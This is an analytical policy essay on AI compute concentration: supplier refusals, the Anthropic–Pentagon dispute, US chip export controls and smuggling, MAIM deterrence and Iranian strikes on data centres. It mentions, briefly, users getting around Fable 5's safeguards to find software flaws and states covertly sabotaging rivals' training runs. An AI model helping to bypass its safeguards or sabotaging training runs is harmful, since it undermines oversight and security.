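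Anthropic's position was stronger when it had something its rivals lacked, such as the hacking ability of its new model, Mythos Preview, in April 2026. Senior White House officials met Amodei that month to discuss working together on Mythos. News reports cited by the district court said that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying the model. None of this shows that officials accepted the two limits in return. Gupta mentions reports that Anthropic's rules for classified military work would differ from its usual ones, so it is unclear how much either side gave up.

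Anthropic could also afford to lose the contract, which was worth at most $200 million over two years. That is about 2 per cent of what the company now spends on compute and infrastructure in a single quarter. The appeals court noted that Anthropic's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the ban. The supply-chain label threatened much more business than the contract, and Anthropic told the court it might lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. A smaller company that depended on defence customers would have found that risk much harder to take.

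### Satellites over Crimea and Iran

In 2022 Ukraine sent sea drones loaded with explosives towards Russian warships in Crimea. The drones communicated through Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. They lost their connection on the way and washed ashore. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had switched off existing coverage, then corrected this to say coverage had never been active there and Musk had refused a Ukrainian request to extend it. Musk said agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war.

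This refusal worked, at least for that attack. Ukraine had no comparable network to switch to at short notice and, as Gupta points out, no legal standing to compel Musk. But it still used sea drones against the Russian fleet at Sevastopol that October. In 2023 the Pentagon began paying for Starlink service in Ukraine under a contract, which made the service less dependent on Musk's goodwill.

During the 2026 war with Iran, Planet Labs, an American company that sells satellite images, announced that it would indefinitely withhold images of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone at the White House's request. It would still release some in urgent cases or when it judged this to be in the public interest. The American military has its own satellites, so the restriction mainly affected people trying to follow the war independently. Gupta complains that they were left with "US-approved facts".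 Some could turn to European or Chinese companies, which also sell satellite images and had no duty to follow the White House's request.

Both decisions limited access to a wartime capability, but it is not obvious that either made the war less destructive. Musk may have prevented an escalation, or he may have protected warships that later fired missiles at Ukrainian cities. Withholding images can protect soldiers from attack, but it can also hide harm to civilians. Concentrated ownership gives the owner's judgement great influence in such cases, whether or not that judgement is good.

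### The government orders a model off

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5 was the public version, with safeguards against dangerous uses. Mythos 5 was the same model with some safeguards removed, for a limited group of users. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

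Officials were concerned that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use it to find flaws in software. Anthropic considered the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. It complied anyway and disabled both models for all customers. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

According to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), warnings from Amazon and other companies had prompted the restrictions. Amazon owns many of the machines Anthropic uses, so when a company rents its hardware, the hardware's owner may also become involved in decisions about the company's models.

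In late June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to about 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. It lifted the controls completely on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks in the models. The episode lasted 18 days and showed that Washington could withdraw a leading model from users around the world with a single order to one company, though it had little to do with military use.

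Forcing a company to provide a service may be harder than forcing it to stop. A company can disable a model in a day, but retraining it to stop refusing certain tasks requires skilled staff who may not want to help. Hegseth never used the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, so the courts did not have to decide whether the Act could override the company's terms. China's government may have less difficulty compelling companies because, as Gupta notes, its National Intelligence Law requires them to cooperate with the security services.

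### When refusal works

| Case | Could users go elsewhere? | What governments could do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Unit 8200 | Yes, to other cloud companies | Israel had little power over an American company | The unit reportedly moved its data |
| Anthropic and the Pentagon | Yes, within months | Washington threatened to compel supply, then excluded the company | The Pentagon turned to rivals |
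| Starlink near Crimea | Not in time | Ukraine could not compel SpaceX | The attack failed |
| Planet Labs and Iran | Partly, to foreign companies | Washington requested the limit | Fewer images reached the public |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Partly, to other models | Washington ordered the limit | Access stopped for up to 18 days |

A supplier's refusal is most effective when the customer has no substitute. A few American companies own most of the world's AI compute, but this concentration is not enough to make a refusal effective, because a customer needs only one of them to agree. Competition also gives each company a reason to accept business that another turns down.

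A company's refusal matters more when switching to another supplier is expensive or slow, but usually only for a while. A refusal can be decisive if the customer needs the service immediately, as Ukraine did for its sea drones. The Pentagon could keep using Claude while it brought in other models, so it never faced a sudden gap. Unit 8200 apparently moved its recordings before Microsoft cut it off, which suggests that a public investigation can give the customer time to leave.

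A government has the most power over a supplier when both are in the same country. Washington can offer an American company contracts, threaten it with exclusion or order it to stop serving others. A foreign army has much less influence over that company, so smaller countries that rent American AI are more exposed to refusals than the Pentagon is. Gupta adds that a supplier could weaken a service without openly refusing, for example by slowing it down or replacing the best model with an older one.

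A supplier also needs a way to detect or prevent forbidden uses. Starlink could control coverage by location, but Anthropic would probably not have known if the Pentagon had broken its contract. Still, the Pentagon fought hard to remove the two limits, which suggests officials expected written terms to constrain them even without monitoring.

During the war with Iran, Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. Gupta describes these as the first publicly confirmed military attacks on commercial AI infrastructure. Data-centre owners who expect more attacks might turn away military work, or they might want closer ties with the armed forces that can protect them. Neither response would affect an army that runs an open-weight model on its own chips.

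## Has denying chips to a rival slowed the contest or sharpened it?

When a company refuses a customer, the customer can often buy from a competitor. Since October 2022 the American government has tried to remove that option for China by restricting which chips any supplier may sell it. China has plenty of money and engineers, so if scarce computing power produces restraint, its AI industry is a good place to look for it. Any restraint there would be forced and would apply to only one side of the contest.

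### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, decides which chips need an export licence. BIS says the purpose is to restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips or to make chips "critical for military advantage".

The rules score each chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. The 2022 rule required a licence for chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia soon offered China the A800 and H800, which calculated as fast as the restricted chips but had slower links to other chips.

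In October 2023 BIS replaced its link-speed test with a test of performance density, which is a chip's performance score divided by its area. It also extended licensing to 43 countries to stop middlemen from passing chips on, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scored about 2,370, just under the 2,400 at which a chip of its density needed a licence. Navies in the 1920s similarly built cruisers right up to the treaty limit.

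Goods made abroad may also need an American licence if the factory uses American technology or equipment, so TSMC cannot freely make advanced AI chips for Chinese companies. A third round of rules in December 2024, aimed at stopping China from making its own advanced chips, extended this power to more foreign-made equipment. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing* reports that BIS also added more than 140 names to its Entity List, a register of organisations that face extra licence requirements.

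| Date | American policy | What Chinese companies could still obtain |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for chips with fast calculation and fast links | A800 and H800 |
| October 2023 | Density test replaces link-speed test | H20 |
| April 2025 | Licence required for the H20 | Rented, smuggled or domestic chips |
| Summer 2025 | H20 sales allowed again | H20, against Beijing's wishes |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200 | Some H200s, if Beijing let them in |
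| November 2026 | Licences for large-scale rental abroad | Smaller rentals and domestic chips |

### The H20 and H200 reversals

The Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 but later reversed the decision. In return for permission to sell, Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of the revenue, according to Observer's *Nvidia Tops Wall Street Estimates* (2025). China's government then reportedly banned the chip over security concerns, and Nvidia reportedly stopped making it.

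In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much better chip than the H20. The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says he checks out Nvidia memes* cites an estimate that the H200 has about twice the H20's performance, but the gap depends on the task. The H200 is between six and seven times as fast at raw calculation, which matters most for training. It moves data from memory only about 20 per cent faster, and memory speed often determines how quickly a chip can run a finished model.

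Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that the conditions BIS attached to H200 sales to China in January 2026 included a 25 per cent tariff as the chips passed through the United States and a cap of half the quantity sold to American customers. Jeffrey Kessler, the official responsible for export controls, said that controlled sales would strengthen American technology. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, thought the chips were about "the future of military warfare". Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that his committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill that would let Congress block licences for such sales.

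China's shortage of computing power in 2026 was partly its own government's choice, and that government turned out to be a larger obstacle to chip imports than the US government. House records described in Radar Online's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026) show that the Commerce Department approved 879,868 advanced chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, though they don't establish that all of the chips arrived. Financial Express reports that about 600,000 H200s were held in Hong Kong, waiting for permission to enter the mainland, because China's government wanted companies to use domestic processors. If each H200 counts as one H100, these chips would have added about a fifth to ChinaTalk's estimate of China's computing power.

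On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s and related chips to China, without explaining why. Its newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remained banned there (CBS News, *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*). In early December congressional leaders agreed to add three more controls to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. These would target smuggling, give Congress more oversight of chip exports, and press allies to stop selling China chipmaking equipment (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). Congress had not yet passed the bill.

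### Signs that China has slowed

Chinese developers have repeatedly said they lack chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told an interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. DeepSeek reported in December 2025 that its V3.2 model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it had been trained with less computing power. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, then technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a huge amount to research.

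Tencent told investors in late 2025 that it would spend less on equipment that year than it had planned because it could not get enough AI chips, even though it had the money and wanted to spend it. This is harder to dismiss than a complaint about chips from a developer whose model is behind, since that developer has an obvious reason to blame the hardware.

Domestic production has not filled the gap. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make at most 200,000 of them that year. In December 2025, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that Huawei's output for the year would provide about 5 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's, falling to about 2 per cent by 2027 as Nvidia grew faster. McGuire worked on chip controls in the Biden administration and favours strict ones, so he isn't neutral. But *Data centers full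 of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Jacob Feldgoise, Hanna Dohmen and Bresnick, 2026) also reports that China cannot make enough advanced AI chips for its own companies.

Huawei got some of its supply because the controls failed. Gregory Allen of CSIS reported in 2025 that front companies had got TSMC to make more than two million chip dies for Huawei. Huawei's main AI processor uses two dies, so this was enough for about a million processors, five times the annual output that Kessler described.

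The controls probably don't account for the whole American lead. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend about $53 billion on AI and cloud computing over three years. The five largest American owners of compute spent more than four times that in a single quarter of 2026. Chinese companies might have bought fewer chips than American ones even with unrestricted access. Still, the statements and the production estimates together are good evidence that scarcity has forced China to train fewer large models and to run them for fewer customers.

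### Smuggled chips

In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because smugglers keep their sales secret.

The *Financial Times* found Chinese dealers selling Nvidia's banned B200 chips in mid-2025 at about 50 per cent above the American price. In the Tullock contest, such a mark-up would have little effect on two otherwise equal rivals. Each would spend 24 instead of 25 on a prize of 100, and the one paying extra would still win 40 per cent of the time. But smuggling cannot supply millions of chips at that price, so the controls work more like a cap on what China can buy than a tax.

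The US Commerce and Justice Departments said in November 2026 that they had charged 17 people in six investigations involving billions of dollars' worth of chips, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*.

The best-known suspect is Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, but the allegations against it remain unproven. It split from a Chinese games and cloud company in 2023 and soon bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips for sites in Malaysia and Indonesia. *禁售的輝達AI晶片是否流向中國*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, relays an October 2025 *New York Times* report that American officials suspected some chips had gone on to China but had no firm proof. Trade records suggested that most of the chips came from the American branch of a Chinese company that Washington had penalised for supplying the military, according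 to Znews' *Người phụ nữ bí ẩn đang gây rắc rối cho Nvidia*. Buying from that seller doesn't show that Megaspeed worked for the Chinese military.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* report that American intelligence officials had concluded a former Megaspeed executive was a Chinese intelligence asset, which Beijing denies. In November 2026 the two departments confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed and said Nvidia had put the company on a "no sell" list in June 2025. A Malaysian subsidiary allegedly kept receiving large shipments for eight months after that. Nvidia says the Commerce Department had given permission, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*.

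Megaspeed says that inspections by Nvidia and by the American and Malaysian authorities found no violations, and Nvidia says it found no evidence of diversion. NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened* notes that serving Chinese customers from Malaysia was not in itself illegal. At $30,000 to $40,000 a chip, $2 billion would buy 50,000 to 67,000 chips, or about 2 per cent of ChinaTalk's estimate for China. Even if Megaspeed had smuggled all of them, this one case would be better evidence about enforcement than about the balance of computing power.

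### Rented chips

Chinese companies could rent restricted chips that stayed abroad, which was simpler than smuggling them. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that the controls covered shipments of chips to China, or to Chinese companies elsewhere, but not remote access. Renters don't need to obtain a machine, unlike the buyers who weakened American supercomputer controls in the 1990s by clustering legal machines.

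BIS tried to close this gap on 19 November 2026. Its new rule requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the data centre will give a Chinese company access to more computing power than about 750 H100s provide. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says the same limit applies to chips a foreign data centre already owns if it later starts using them this way. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) notes an exemption for commercial recommendation systems, such as those in online shops.

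The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers diversion likely. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

Rental seems to have been worth far more than licensed sales. The bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue over the next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Licensed sales to China had been about $10 billion a year. But Nvidia expected no overall loss, because it had more orders than it could fill. If Nvidia is right, the rule will change who gets the chips without reducing how many the world buys.

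The controls also don't stop people outside China from using Chinese models. Bresnick and his co-authors count at least 16 companies outside China that offer DeepSeek's latest model, some of them on American chips. When a Chinese developer publishes a model's parameters, foreign companies can supply the hardware to run it.

### Has either side eased off?

China's shortage has not led the large American companies to spend less, although the contest model suggests it would. The most likely reason is that they compete mainly with one another, so a shortage in China gives Google little reason to spend less on competing with OpenAI.

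China's government has responded by investing in its chip industry and retaliating. In 2024 it set up a third national chip fund, worth about $47 billion. The day after the United States issued new rules in December 2024, China banned exports of gallium and germanium to the United States. Both metals are used in chips and military equipment. After the rental rule, China's commerce ministry promised further countermeasures without naming them. Beijing had wanted self-sufficiency in chips long before 2022, but the controls gave Chinese companies, which had generally preferred Nvidia's products, a strong reason to buy from domestic suppliers.

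The controls have therefore slowed one competitor's use of computing power but made both governments more determined. This is close to what happens in the contest model when the price is high.

### What can be shown about military AI?

Nearly all the evidence of shortage concerns commercial developers. Nobody has published evidence that the controls delayed a Chinese weapon or led China's armed forces to buy fewer weapons. Representative Michael McCaul's claim that selling the chips means "arming China" is also hard to test, because outsiders rarely learn what a particular chip is used for.

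Purchase records show that military-linked institutions got restricted chips in small numbers, though secret purchases may have been much larger. Reuters reviewed Chinese tender documents in January 2024 and found that dozens of military bodies, state institutes and universities had bought Nvidia chips after the ban. The Harbin Institute of Technology, which the United States had sanctioned for helping the military, bought six A100s in May 2023 to train a model. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had earlier found 97 AI chips in Chinese military purchase records from 2020, almost all of them American-designed.

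Six chips are too few to train a frontier model, but they can train a small one that recognises ships or vehicles. An army can also run a model that a commercial company has trained. In October 2025 Reuters reported that the state arms manufacturer Norinco had shown a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's model. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek-based system could assess 10,000 battlefield situations in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners. Neither example shows how well these systems would work in a war.

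The rental rule also leaves room for military uses. A cluster of 750 H100s is too small to train a frontier model in a reasonable time, but it could run dozens of copies of a large open-weight model. AISI's results suggest that this would be enough for many cyberattacks. Other American rules forbid supplying the Chinese military at any scale, but a data centre can obey them only if it knows who its customer really is.

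The controls could still affect military power in the long run if the most important capabilities appear first in the largest models. The chip shortage that holds back China's companies would then hold back its military too, unless the government gave the military first claim on the chips. A state that expects the largest models to gain these capabilities first also has more reason to worry about a rival's lead.

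### When a lead is a reason to attack

The argument that a lead in AI could provoke a preventive attack assumes that the leader's computing power will give it a decisive military advantage, and that the rival sees this coming and doesn't trust the leader to use the advantage gently. It also assumes that attacking now would prevent the advantage but attacking later would fail, and that the rival expects to lose less by attacking than by waiting.

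Powell's work on shifting power explains why the leader and its rival might not make a deal. Suppose they dispute something worth 1 a year for ten years. If the rival attacks today, it has a 50 per cent chance of winning everything and loses 1 from the fighting either way, so attacking is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. If it waits a year, the leader's AI reduces the rival's chance of victory to 10 per cent. Fighting for the remaining nine years would then be worth 0.1 × 9 − 1 = −0.1, so the rival could no longer credibly threaten war and the leader could keep everything.

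The leader can offer at most 1 in the first year, which is less than the 4 the rival expects from war. Because a war would harm the leader as well, the leader would also promise a share of the later years, but nothing would make it keep that promise. A smaller shift would not cause this problem. If the rival's chance of winning fell only to 45 per cent, a later war would be worth 3.05 to it, and an offer of the whole first year would bring its total from peace to 4.05, more than the 4 it expects from war now.

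The danger that a rival will attack depends on how sudden and large a shift in power it expects. Chip controls could raise that danger by widening the gap, or reduce it by convincing the weaker side that an attack would fail. Waiting is also more attractive when it is unclear whether AI gives a decisive advantage, as it was for the American officials who thought the Soviet bomb was twenty years away.

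Japan's decision to go to war in 1941 is a worrying precedent for cutting off a rival's supplies. Japan got most of its oil from the United States, which cut off sales that summer after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina. Japan's navy had perhaps two years of reserves, and its leaders chose to fight while they still had fuel. The embargo was a response to Japanese expansion, so it was not the only cause of the war. Chips differ importantly from oil because a country that can't buy new ones can keep using those it has.

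Chip controls may sharpen the contest most dangerously over Taiwan, where TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. A war there could destroy the factories. If China cannot buy their best chips anyway, it has less to lose from their destruction, while the United States has more. But Chinese manufacturers still depend on Taiwan for many ordinary chips, and an invasion would harm China badly in other ways. There is no public evidence that chip controls have made China more willing to invade.

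### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that rivals would not stand by while one state built superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The state could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the system, and everyone might suffer if it lost control, so other states would have a reason to sabotage the project in either case.

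The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A worried state could spy on a rival, then secretly corrupt its training run. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and as a last resort bomb them. Each government would know that its bid for dominance would probably fail, so none would try. The paper suggests that governments tell one another how they would escalate, and build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

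MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name implies. A nuclear power retaliates after an attack, and everyone can see that the attack has happened. Under MAIM, a state has to act before its rival succeeds, using intelligence that may be wrong. This makes MAIM closer to a threat of preventive attack than of retaliation.

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold called this an observability problem in a 2025 essay. Spies might miss an algorithmic breakthrough that needed no new data centre, or mistake an ordinary project for a bid for dominance and prompt a needless attack. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that the final stage of AI development might move too fast for anyone to respond, so states would need clear limits much earlier and far better monitoring. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND doubted that the proposal would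 be stable, partly because attacks on another power's data centres could lead to a wider war.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that deterrence was still the best option. Their case is strongest against an open race, since states may be tempted to sabotage a dangerous project with or without a doctrine, and discussing the limits in advance could prevent some mistakes. Deterrence is less convincing as a lasting solution, because a state that had to keep sabotaging its rival would face the problem the United States had with Iraq in Coe's account, and might eventually prefer a war that ended the threat.

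The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's reactor led Saddam Hussein to start a larger, secret weapons programme. Sabotage can therefore delay a project while making its owner more determined to finish it.

MAIM also depends on concentrated computing power, because rivals can plausibly threaten a few enormous data centres. If developers could train equally dangerous models on many small clusters, or on much less hardware, nobody could stop them by attacking a handful of buildings.

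### Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two of Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby explosion damaged a third data centre in Bahrain. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, the strikes put two of the three zones in Amazon's Emirati region out of service. Each zone has its own power and cooling so that the region can survive losing one, but not two. Several large Emirati banks and the ride-hailing company Careem reported disruption.

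AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) described the early disruption as localised and limited, and reported that Amazon was advising customers to move to other regions. In April, Amazon lost a second zone in Bahrain, which took that whole region offline. In September, the company said it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or in one of the Emirati zones. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports that most customers had already moved, using backups where they had them.

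Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they chose the Bahrain site because Amazon handled American military work there. Amazon declined to comment. An Air Force contractor told reporters that the United States keeps classified work on its own soil, though he thought the strikes might have affected some contractors' data.

The Guards claimed in July that they had destroyed Amazon's Bahrain centre with cruise missiles, in retaliation for an American strike on an unfinished nuclear power plant. Nobody has confirmed this, and Amazon's Bahrain region was already offline, as TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) points out. In April, Iran had threatened Stargate UAE, a planned $30 billion AI data centre in Abu Dhabi backed by OpenAI and other companies.

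These attacks are poor evidence that a lead in AI provokes war. The United States and Israel were already bombing Iran, and Iran gave the war as its reason. It attacked general cloud services, and there is no sign that it wanted to stop anyone from training a powerful model. The attacks show that cheap drones can disable data centres whose security is designed to keep out intruders. They also show that an owner that reportedly serves both banks and armed forces may put the banks at risk.

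These attacks are mixed evidence for MAIM. Iran showed that a state would carry out such an attack, but the attacks did not end the American campaign, and nightly American strikes resumed in July. Customers with backups could also carry on elsewhere. Similarly, an AI developer with copies of its model in several places would lose time and chips but could continue its project. Any state trying to stop the leading American projects would also have to reach data centres in the United States, which are much farther from their likely attackers than Bahrain is from Iran.

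### What players do in a simulated race

Governments have not yet faced a clear bid for superintelligence, so some researchers use games to explore how they might behave. In *Intelligence Rising*, players take the roles of governments and leading AI companies over several simulated years. They choose policies and research projects, and facilitators decide the outcomes.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, draws on 43 games played over four years. Races tended to destabilise the simulated world, and players often struggled to reconcile the interests of companies and governments. Players frequently reached international agreements, but these were often fragile. Poor cybersecurity could undo a lead, and unexpected crises sometimes changed the course of a game. Good outcomes usually required cooperation between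 players who had strong reasons to compete.

These findings fit the theory of preventive attack, but the designers built many of the same ideas into the game. Under its rules, AI can become extremely powerful during the game, which gives players a reason to race. The paper relies on what facilitators observed across games that differed in many ways, and the game's main purpose was to teach people about AI governance. Players also know that nobody will die if they attack and that the game will end in a few hours, so they may take risks that a president would not.

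*Intelligence Rising* therefore can't show how often a real lead would cause a war, or whether concentrated computing power makes one more likely. Lin-Greenberg could isolate the effect of losing a pilot because his crises were otherwise identical. A comparable test would give some groups a world with two owners of advanced compute and other groups the same world with ten owners, then repeat each version many times.

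## How quickly does an expensive AI capability become affordable to others?

Ten countries or companies may soon have a capability that only two have today, because training a model of any given quality gets cheaper every year. The price of the cheapest machine that could find a DES encryption key fell 2,000-fold in 29 years. If the cost of training an AI model of a given quality falls threefold a year, a fairly cautious estimate, the same drop would take about seven years.

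### Catching up while the leader moves on

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains how poorer developers can reach an old level of performance while the richest ones stay ahead. If a developer spends i dollars on training, the model's performance is p = f_a(f_h(i)), where f_h gives the number of operations the money buys and f_a gives the performance those operations produce. Cheaper chips raise f_h, and better algorithms raise f_a.

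Every such improvement lowers the cost of reaching an existing level of performance, so more developers can afford it (the access effect). It also lets the same budget produce a better model (the performance effect), so when a small company becomes able to match last year's best model, the largest company can build a better one.

Suppose that a new capability, such as breaking into a well-defended network, would cost $300 million to build, and that this cost falls threefold each year. A large company has $100 million to spend on training, a smaller company has $10 million and a university group has $1 million. The large company can afford to build the capability after one year, the smaller company about two years after that, and the university group another two years later. But by the time the smaller company can build it, the large company's $100 million buys training that would have cost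 $1 billion when the large company first had the capability. The large company may well have found another capability by then that nobody else can afford.

Some actual costs have fallen at about this rate. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, which means the cost fell nearly fourfold a year. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing power to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to have matched it for a tenth of the price.

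The example leaves out some advantages of being large. Leading developers keep raising their budgets. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of hardware and energy for a frontier model's final training run has risen about 3.5-fold each year since 2020. If the large company's budget grew that fast, it would be spending about $1.4 billion by the time the smaller one caught up. Leading developers have also become more secretive. OpenAI published the design, data and training methods of GPT-2 in 2019, but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. New methods now reach poorer developers mainly when employees change jobs, someone leaks them, or another team has the same idea.

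### From $100 million to $1 million

If a capability costs $100 million to build today and the cost falls by a factor of g each year, it will cost $1 million after ln 100 ÷ ln g years. That time depends heavily on g, and researchers disagree about the value of g.

The best-known estimate of the rate of progress is threefold a year, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) suggests a faster rate, about sixfold a year. It puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of ability, so that models that never took the same test can be compared. The highest estimates come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which looks at models that reached a given level of ability with less training than any earlier model.

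| Yearly fall in cost | Years until it costs $1 million | Source of the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 4.2 | *Algorithmic progress in language models* |
| Sixfold | 2.6 | Ho and colleagues |
| Sixteenfold | 1.7 | MIRI, median across levels of ability |
| Sixtyfold | 1.1 | MIRI, weighted average across the same levels |

The threefold rate covers 2012 to 2023 and only pre-training, the first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. MIRI's rates cover 2023 to 2025 and include post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to reason and follow instructions. MIRI also measures how quickly anyone can repeat what somebody else has already done, which is probably easier than doing it first. The sixteenfold and sixtyfold rates come from the same data but differ because the higher one depends on how much weight the post's author chose to give each level of ability.

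Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates that range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Developers rarely disclose how much computing power they used, so researchers often fit a trend to a handful of models. Statistical models that use more data depend on doubtful assumptions, such as that every company has equally good algorithms at a given time. Developers may also train for the benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is. The article's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. In the example, tenfold a year means two years, and the range is 1.2 to 6.6 years.

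Some efficiency improvements help more in larger training runs. In one experiment that Epoch AI discusses, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If this pattern continues at larger scales, rates of efficiency improvement measured on the largest models will overstate the gains for developers with small budgets. However, the experiment used tiny models, and applying its results at frontier scale means extrapolating by about five orders of magnitude.

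All four rates in the table are measured in operations, not dollars. Chips also get cheaper, by about 1.3-fold a year according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Multiplying this by the threefold rate gives 3.9-fold a year, which shortens the wait from 4.2 years to 3.4. But developers also pay for staff, data and failed experiments, which may not get cheaper at the same rate.

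### When does a lead stop mattering?

A company's lead in an AI capability can disappear once programs do the task almost perfectly. Programs have recognised more than 99 per cent of handwritten digits since the early 2000s, so a company with a thousand times more computing power can hardly do better.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this by comparing a developer whose spending grows exponentially with one whose spending stays fixed, while both benefit from better chips and algorithms. If the measure of performance has an upper limit, the performance gap eventually closes. If it has no limit, the gap closes only when performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power, an extremely slow rate. The developer whose spending grows therefore keeps its lead on most measures without a limit, such as the length of the tasks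 a model can complete.

Whether a richer developer's lead shrinks can depend on whether users care about the difference in success rates or the ratio of error rates. Under one common scaling law, halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. A developer with 90 times the computing power of a rival might have an error rate of 5 per cent when the rival's is 10 per cent, and later 0.5 per cent when the rival's is 1 per cent. The gap in success rates has shrunk from five percentage points to half a point, but the richer developer's model still makes half as many mistakes.

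A criminal who wants to break into a particular hospital needs a model good enough to do so, and gains little from a better one. Two armies whose systems fight each other care which system is better, so even a small lead could be valuable. Pilz and colleagues make the same point about financial trading, where a slight advantage in speed can win most of the profit. A large owner of computing power may therefore keep its military advantage over a rival state long after criminals have acquired everything they need.

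### What users pay

Newcomers don't have to train a model if they can pay to use one. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) uses prices from April 2024 to October 2025 to calculate the cost of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming. That cost fell between fivefold and tenfold a year. The figures include the full cost of running each test, because newer models often cost less per token but use more tokens. Prices fell fastest for the best models. On a test of advanced science questions, the price of a score in the top band fell 31-fold a year, compared with only 1.7-fold in the lowest band. The programming results were so sparse that the cost of a given score there may not have fallen at all.

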